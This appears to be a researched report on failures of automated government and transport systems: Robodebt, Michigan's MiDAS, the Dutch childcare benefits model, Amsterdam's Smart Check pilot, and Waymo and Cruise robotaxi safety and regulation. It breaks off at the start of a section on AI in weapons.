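Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the second half. She correctly reports that she has no income while on the benefit. For simplicity, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight (the real rates were different). She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

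| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on her actual income | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on her averaged income | None claimed | A$175 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | A$425 |

The alleged debt comes to A$5,525 over 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing. She would have to disprove it, perhaps years later, by finding payslips or bank statements that showed when she had worked.

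Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it fails for people with casual, seasonal or interrupted work, who are among the most likely to need unemployment benefit. A mismatch between tax records and reported income was a fair reason to ask recipients about their earnings, and some had been overpaid. But the department was wrong to treat a failure to reply as proof of a debt.

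According to the Federal Court of Australia, the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### What officials knew

This fault could be found without auditing a complicated model. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. A policy adviser warned that debts calculated from averages might be wrong. In February 2015 officials told two ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. One of them, Scott Morrison, agreed that the officials should develop the plan and work on the necessary legislation.

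By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved a package of measures that officials expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the income matching that became Robodebt. After the launch, a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for debts, but the scheme continued.

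The government's lawyers could predict the failure, but the document Cabinet approved left out their warning. The system was therefore deployed without being properly understood partly because what some people in the government knew did not reach others.

In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts from averages alone, and recipients began a class action. In 2020 it cancelled the debts, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised. A settlement approved in June 2021 provided A$112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as covering interest for certain recipients and legal costs.

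A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). It found that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and broken the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to a summary by APRA, the country's banking regulator (*Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report*, 2024). The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage reprinted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

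The inquiry also published thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had not seen. Two recipients used them to challenge the 2021 settlement, alleging that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Australia's attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, called it the largest class action settlement in the country's history.

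The court approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. Because the parties settled, no judge ruled on whether individual officials had committed misconduct. Recipients can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on their case, or apply for more with evidence of their losses. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individual payments for mid-2028. The agreement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a relative or partner died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The judge, Jonathan Beach, said there were many documented deaths connected with the debts.

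### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan had made a similar mistake two years earlier. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a US$47 million computer system, MiDAS, that could decide by itself that a claimant had committed fraud and set the penalty. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported 53,633 findings of fraud by mid-2015. When the state reviewed some of them, it found that 93% were wrong.

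The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in August 2015. It then began reviewing about 28,000 cases in which its staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that reviewers had reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5%. The error rate was much lower in these cases than in the fully automatic ones, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

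In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a three-month quarter. Someone who worked for the first six weeks and then claimed benefits would appear to have been working while claiming. The U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also reports that, because of a fault in importing records, the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

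Michigan's agency said it was reviewing the cases of 40,000 people, and press accounts often state that all of them were falsely accused. The agency upheld more than half of the staff-assisted findings it had checked by May 2017. If the two reversal rates applied to all the cases of each kind, about two-thirds of the accusations were wrong. That estimate may be too high, because the agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. Some of those claimants may have been overpaid even though no one could prove it.

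### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authorities used a statistical model, and it is harder to tell how much of the harm the model caused. The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, based on their income, and calculates the final amount later. Families on low incomes can receive up to 96% of the cost and those on high incomes about a third, so a poor family has much more to lose if the authorities decide it was not entitled to the money.

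In 2013 the authorities introduced a "risk classification model" to estimate how likely an application was to be incorrect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs it from government papers and an investigation by the national data-protection regulator. The developers compared past applications that staff had judged correct with ones they had judged incorrect, and chose several dozen risk factors. An application's risk score was the sum of the points it received for each factor it met. The authorities automatically approved low-scoring applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. Part of the model was self-learning and could change how it scored people without a programmer rewriting it.

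One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without it received higher scores. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. This defence is weak because the answer changed the score. A benefits agency may need to check whether a foreign parent lives in the country legally, since eligibility depends on that, but it can do so without treating every foreign parent as more likely to submit a false claim.

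The design could also have reinforced earlier prejudice. If officials had checked foreign families more often, they would have found more of those families' mistakes, and the model would have learned to associate foreigners with errors. It is uncertain how far this happened in the Dutch case. Arrest records pose the same problem for a score like COMPAS.

### What happened to flagged families

When the model selected a family, their payments were suspended immediately. The official reviewing the case received no explanation of the score. Parents had to send more evidence of their entitlement, but when they asked what was missing, the authorities often did not answer.

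Officials could reclaim a family's entire childcare benefit over a missing signature on the contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the family's own share of the cost. For example, if childcare cost €12,500 a year, a poorer family might receive 96% of this, or €12,000, and a richer one a third, or about €4,200. If each paid €100 too little of its own share, the poorer family could owe €12,000 and the richer one about €4,200.

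Officials could label such parents as fraudsters. If they had received more than €10,000 a year or owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed, without checking, that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Parents judged this way could not repay in instalments. The authorities had adopted the €3,000 limit to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster. They were also under pressure to recover enough money to cover the cost of fraud detection, which gave them an incentive to reclaim money whether or not the accusation was correct.

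Some families lost their homes or went bankrupt. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

| What happened | Main source of the harm |
|---|---|
| Applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores | The model |
| Payments stopped before anyone had found an error | Administrative practice |
| Neither the official nor the family knew the reason for a score | The model's design and administrative secrecy |
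| Families had to repay a whole year's benefit for a small mistake | The law and the authorities' rigid reading of it |
| Families owing more than €3,000 could not pay in instalments | Administrative practice |
| Officials investigated everyone of a particular nationality | Manual searches |

Officials discriminated in manual searches that did not use the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants, at least 97% of whom had not been part of the alert. The cabinet later admitted that parents with foreign or dual nationality had been more likely to face investigation. That admission covers several methods of selection, so it does not isolate the model's effect.

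Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the affair. The model determined which families entered an unusually harsh system, and its secrecy made the selection hard to challenge. Choosing families by lottery would have removed the nationality bias in the scores, but a family chosen by chance could still have lost €12,000 over a missing signature. If a high score had led only to a phone call about the signature, a biased model would have wasted some families' time without ruining them.

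Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. The affair became widely known in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the families had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned the next month. The government promised at least €30,000 to each wrongly accused parent, but the procedure was so complicated that some parents waited years.

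### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam's welfare department knew this history when it began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers screened welfare applications and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped the model would send fewer people to investigators and find a larger share of the applications with errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people in debt collection.

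Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports the findings of a joint investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, the newspaper *Trouw* and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom. Amsterdam gave the journalists several versions of its welfare model and ran tests for them on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Rotterdam had told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

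Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out proxies for them, such as postcodes. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual factors, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

The first test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked those that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

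| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Predictive value | 60.4% | 66.7% |

As with COMPAS, one group had the worse false positive rate and the other the worse predictive value. The city chose to equalise the second row, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model's results were also almost twice as bad for people with non-Western nationalities as for Westerners, even though nationality had been left out of the data. They were 14% worse for men than for women.

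The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before replacing them. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to cases in which a non-Western applicant had made a significant error and more weight to those in which such an applicant had done nothing wrong, and it did the reverse for Western applicants. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in predictive value grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

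A council of welfare recipients and their advocates opposed the project throughout. It persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but argued in March 2022 that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, objected that balancing the model for one pair of groups could leave hidden bias against others, such as migrant women in particular neighbourhoods, and the results for parents partly support this objection.

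### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and this time the flags had consequences. The city had announced in the Dutch Algorithm Register that an enforcement employee would check the model's labels.

The model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Its bias had also reversed, making it 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

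The training data probably explains the extra flags. More than half of the cases in it had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. A threshold suited to the training cases was too low for the people being screened, and the city could have raised it. Nobody has explained the reversed bias. The correction may have gone too far for the new applicants, or they may have differed from the old ones. Chance could also account for some of it, since the 1,600 applications include fairly few wrongly flagged people in each group. The accounts also disagree about the comparison with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the manual screening.

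Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model, but he could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot with such bias. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

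Stopping was reasonable on this evidence, and few applicants had been exposed to the model by then. But the city went back to caseworkers whom its own test had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that this was also a choice. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. De Zwart would have preferred to use the technology to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

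### The European Union's high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. According to the Act's *Recital 58*, this is because people who depend on benefits are in a weak position in relation to the authorities. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, three months after the Dutch cabinet resigned. The affair probably strengthened the case for covering welfare, but the Commission had begun preparing AI rules before the resignation, so the timing does not prove that the affair was the cause.

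High-risk systems are allowed, but their developers must manage the risks, check the data for bias, keep logs and make human supervision possible. The European Commission's *Essential Services* classes software as high-risk even if it only flags applications for a possible fraud check and an official decides what to do next, because a flag can itself delay or suspend a payment. The Dutch risk model and Smart Check would both fit that description. The guidance was still a draft open to comment in mid-2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*.

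Robodebt probably would not have counted as AI under the Act, whose definition is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The Act also would not have abolished the Dutch €3,000 limit or the practice of reclaiming a whole year's benefit, since those were matters of welfare law and administration. In Australia and Michigan, the protection that mattered came from ordinary law on how officials may calculate income and prove a debt.

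The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. The rules for welfare systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

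The same amendment lets more organisations use sensitive personal data to look for bias, where this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. The Act previously gave this permission to developers of high-risk systems, and now also gives it to the agencies that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. This removes an obstacle, because an agency that holds no data on ethnicity cannot easily tell whether its software treats ethnic groups differently.

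Authorities in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia have continued to use algorithms to look for benefit fraud, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*. In May 2026, a Dutch commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times (*recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*, 2026).

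## Driverless taxis on public roads, 2020 to 2026

Road deaths are so rare that a company can test its cars for years and learn almost nothing about how often they will kill someone. Amsterdam could detect bias in its welfare model with a small pilot because wrong flags are much more common.

This became a practical problem in 2020, when Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. Unlike the Uber test car in Tempe, Waymo's taxis carry no operator, though remote staff can advise them. Liu, Boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, counted ten American cities with public Waymo rides by early 2026. The Chinese company Baidu runs its Apollo Go service in Wuhan and other Chinese cities.

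### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

The standard calculation comes from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Suppose a fleet causes *r* deaths per mile, and every mile carries the same small risk. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than *r*, the fleet must drive so far that a rate of *r* would leave only a 5% chance of a record with no deaths:

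(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *r*) ≈ 3/*r*.

Kalra and Paddock calculated a distance of about 275 million miles from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Paddock said in Fortune (2016) that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Early that year, it reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million miles in July and reached about 360 million by early December.

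However, 275 million miles is enough only if the fleet has been in no fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. A fair comparison has to count this crash, even though the Waymo was standing still, because the human death rate includes crashes like it.

The result also depends on the human rate chosen. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, gives figures for the four areas where Waymo was driving by 2024. Human drivers there had about 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, excluding freeways. This rate counts each vehicle in a crash separately, as a crash rate for a taxi fleet would.

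| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed against 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed against 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |

With one or two fatal crashes, Waymo would have enough mileage by late 2026 to pass a comparison with the human death rate on city streets, but not with the national rate. Passing would show only that Waymo is no worse than human drivers. Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the national rate.

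The calculation also assumes that the risk per mile never changes. Waymo keeps updating its software and expanding to new cities and kinds of road, so miles that an older version drove on Phoenix streets are weak evidence of how safely a newer version drives on Californian freeways. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish a car's safety before its release. Simulations and closed-track tests can add evidence, but mainly about situations that engineers have thought to include.

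### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor. In August 2023 California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions, so the car then drove towards the edge of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

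A car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, so pulling over makes sense after most minor collisions, but it is dangerous if the software has lost track of a person. Engineers who reconstructed the crash for Cruise's lawyers found that a camera on the car had briefly detected the woman's legs, but the software did not classify or track her. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November and changed the software so that the cars would stay put after a crash like this one.

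Cruise's account of the crash to regulators did the company at least as much damage as the crash itself. The next day, its staff showed a video of the crash to officials, including some from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The DMV later said that the video it saw had ended when the car first stopped. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had never pointed out the dragging because they expected officials to see it for themselves. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator.

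The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. That December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was probably not the only reason.

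It is still unclear how Cruise's cars compared with Waymo's overall. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that were serious enough for a person to report to the police, 38 of them in 2023. They judged that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 22% of these, compared with 16% for Waymo. They could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because it had published too little about its mileage.

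### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo is the only American operator whose crash rate outsiders can estimate, because it voluntarily publishes its mileage. The figures below come from Waymo's own comparison, which covers five urban areas through June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
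| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

These rates include crashes that someone else caused. The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. A count that small could vary a good deal by chance, but the data are still consistent with a reduction of 85% to 99%, assuming the benchmark is exact.

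Waymo builds the benchmark from police reports of crashes by human drivers and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, since dense areas have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury rate because roughly 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages.

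The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. A careful driver can avoid turning in front of an oncoming car but has less control over being hit from behind.

The company has an interest in these results, so the independent check from IIHS is valuable. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents across all companies. They then excluded those on private property, those with a human driving and those that were not really crashes, which left 736. They read the description of each and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They kept the 159 crashes that at least two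 of the three researchers agreed would have been reported, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars.

Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Some of the narrower results are much less certain. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but this is based on only three crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it.

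Both studies found that Waymo's taxis had fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they use very different benchmarks. For human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo estimates 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS estimates 1.27. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets its taxis use and adds unreported crashes, while the IIHS area includes Oakland and other places where Waymo was not driving. Waymo's own figure for its taxis in San Francisco, 0.67, is still 47% below the lower benchmark. That comparison is harsh on Waymo, because its figure includes minor injuries that IIHS would have excluded. The advantage looks real, but its size depends heavily on how the human and taxi data are matched.

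Part of the driverless taxis' advantage in injuries comes from cars with nobody inside to hurt, such as those on their way to collect a passenger. About half of the Waymo vehicles in the IIHS crashes were unoccupied. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Without the empty cars, the driverless figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

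Jang also identified a weakness in the federal records, because the companies write the crash descriptions themselves. A language model that read the descriptions identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. The IIHS researchers relied on the same kind of description when they judged that Waymo's cars rarely hit other cars from behind. But when Jang used the contact points instead, automated cars in serious rear-end crashes were still the striking vehicle only about an eighth as often as they were the one struck, while human drivers were in each role equally often.

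Insurance claims offer another way around the problem of unreported crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with newer cars with modern safety features, it had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

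All these studies compare Waymo with human drivers in general, including drunk and distracted ones, so none shows that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Raw crash counts are even less useful. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported that Waymo vehicles were in 536 of California's 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes from January to 19 November 2026, but Waymo runs by far the largest fleet. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reported that the number of Waymo accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while its crash rate per mile was falling.

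### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be about to cross. In 2025 Waymo's taxis sometimes slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove past it. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a taxi started moving while a student was crossing in front of it. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

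NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. Waymo said it had installed a fix on every affected car by November, and in December it formally recalled more than 3,000 vehicles, which in this case meant sending them a software update remotely. But violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reported that the NTSB had begun its own investigation earlier in the year.

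Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations for school buses since March 2026. The lack of citations is some evidence of progress, but schools were closed for much of that period, and the company receives a citation only if a camera or an officer records the violation. NHTSA has not yet said why the first correction failed.

### Freeway construction zones

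Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. In April and May 2026 several of its cars drove past ramp closures or into construction zones in Arizona and California. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told CBS News that it sped up as it passed the construction signs and that police chased it. Waymo paused its freeway service in May, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and resumed freeway rides during the summer.

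The problem returned in the autumn, when three Waymo taxis entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of it spread widely online. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents had followed an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

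Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides in other states too. It said it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and that its service on ordinary streets, with more than half a million trips a week, remained safe. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* also reported Waymo's statement that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

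On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The first concerns closed freeway lanes. The company's filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Waymo was still working on a correction when it filed, and the interim remedy is to keep the vehicles off freeways.

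None of these 11 incidents caused an injury, but 11 is too few to show that the risk was low. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used, 11 incidents without an injury are compatible with a chance of injury as high as 24% per incident. The DMV had good reason not to wait for a larger sample, since people were working in the closed lanes.

The second recall followed a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. When passing traffic hid the officer and the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. A human driver would normally assume that the instruction still applied. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar weakness. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic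 control*.

### How a fleet can be safer on average and still keep failing

A crash rate adds up many kinds of situation. If situation *i* arises *fᵢ* times in a million miles and leads to an injury crash with probability *pᵢ*, then

crash rate = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + *f*₃*p*₃ + …

Ordinary junctions and lane changes account for most of the total because they are so common. Suppose a driver meets a closed lane ten times in a million miles. If people cause an injury in one of every 100,000 such encounters and the software in one of every 1,000, the software is a hundred times worse. But these crashes add only 0.01 to its rate of injury crashes per million miles, which is 0.67 for Waymo. The company could truthfully report an 82% reduction even if its cars handled closed lanes far worse than people do.

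Crash figures also leave out much of the unsafe driving. A taxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not add to the injury count. Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways, where the construction incidents happened, so it could not have shown how the cars would behave at a closed freeway lane.

When one person misreads a row of traffic cones, we learn little about what the next driver will do, but all the cars in a fleet may run the same program and so make the same mistake. On 5 November three cars from one fleet entered the same closure. Shared software should also make repairs easier, because one update reaches every car, but in the school-bus case an inadequate update left the whole fleet liable to repeat the error.

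WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, who thinks that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers overall but often "can't understand context". It also quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who welcomed the freeway ban as a firmer response than regulators had given before. Their views are compatible, because a regulator can keep a fleet off the roads where it fails without giving up the benefit elsewhere, which is the purpose of an operational design domain. However, Waymo and the DMV both learned where the limit should be only after cars had driven beyond it.

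### What American law requires

Most countries require official approval before a new type of vehicle goes on sale. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that its own vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, and contain no driving test for software. States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads, so California could ban Waymo from its own freeways but not from Arizona's.

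NHTSA's main source of information is a 2021 standing order that requires companies to report crashes in which automation was in use during the 30 seconds before impact. At first, almost any contact counted, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Since June 2025, the thresholds have been closer to those for human drivers. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists the current reporting triggers for automated driving systems, which include a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a car that needs towing and a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.

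The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for most of them. The same paper had to estimate total American mileage by scaling up Waymo's, and its two figures for Waymo's share, 49% and 68%, give a total between 250 million and about 350 million miles by the end of 2025. The order also does not cover traffic violations that end without a crash, and the evidence about school buses came largely from school districts. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the present system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

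On 3 September 2026, Tesla began offering rides in Austin in its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA announced an audit within a day, as ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) reported. Federal standards written for human drivers generally require manual controls, and the agency wants to know how Tesla certified the car and which standards the company decided did not apply. It gave Tesla until 30 October to answer, according to The Standard (2026).

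NHTSA has proposed changing the standards to allow cars without manual controls, but the existing standards remain in force until it finishes changing them. Tesla said in October that it hoped to sell Cybercabs to the public by the end of 2026 and to extend the taxi service to Dallas in November.

The audit covers equipment and paperwork, so a Cybercab could pass it without anyone measuring how well it drives. NHTSA is examining Tesla's driving software separately. One investigation covers crashes in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian. Another covers cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. In a third, the agency is asking why Tesla reported some crashes late.

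## Weapons and targeting systems in recent wars, 2020 to 2026

Companies in the United States must report serious crashes involving their driverless taxis, and investigators can usually read the cars' records, but armies have no comparable duty to explain how a weapon or its operator picked a target. Since 2020, journalists, United Nations investigators and campaigners have linked AI to attacks in Libya, Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, often relying on anonymous sources, manufacturers' claims or captured equipment. There is much better evidence for the use of software that helps people choose targets than for the use of weapons that choose targets themselves.

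### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli and drove back fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. Turkey had supplied the government side with advanced weapons, including the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone made by the Turkish company STM. The drone dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using a camera.

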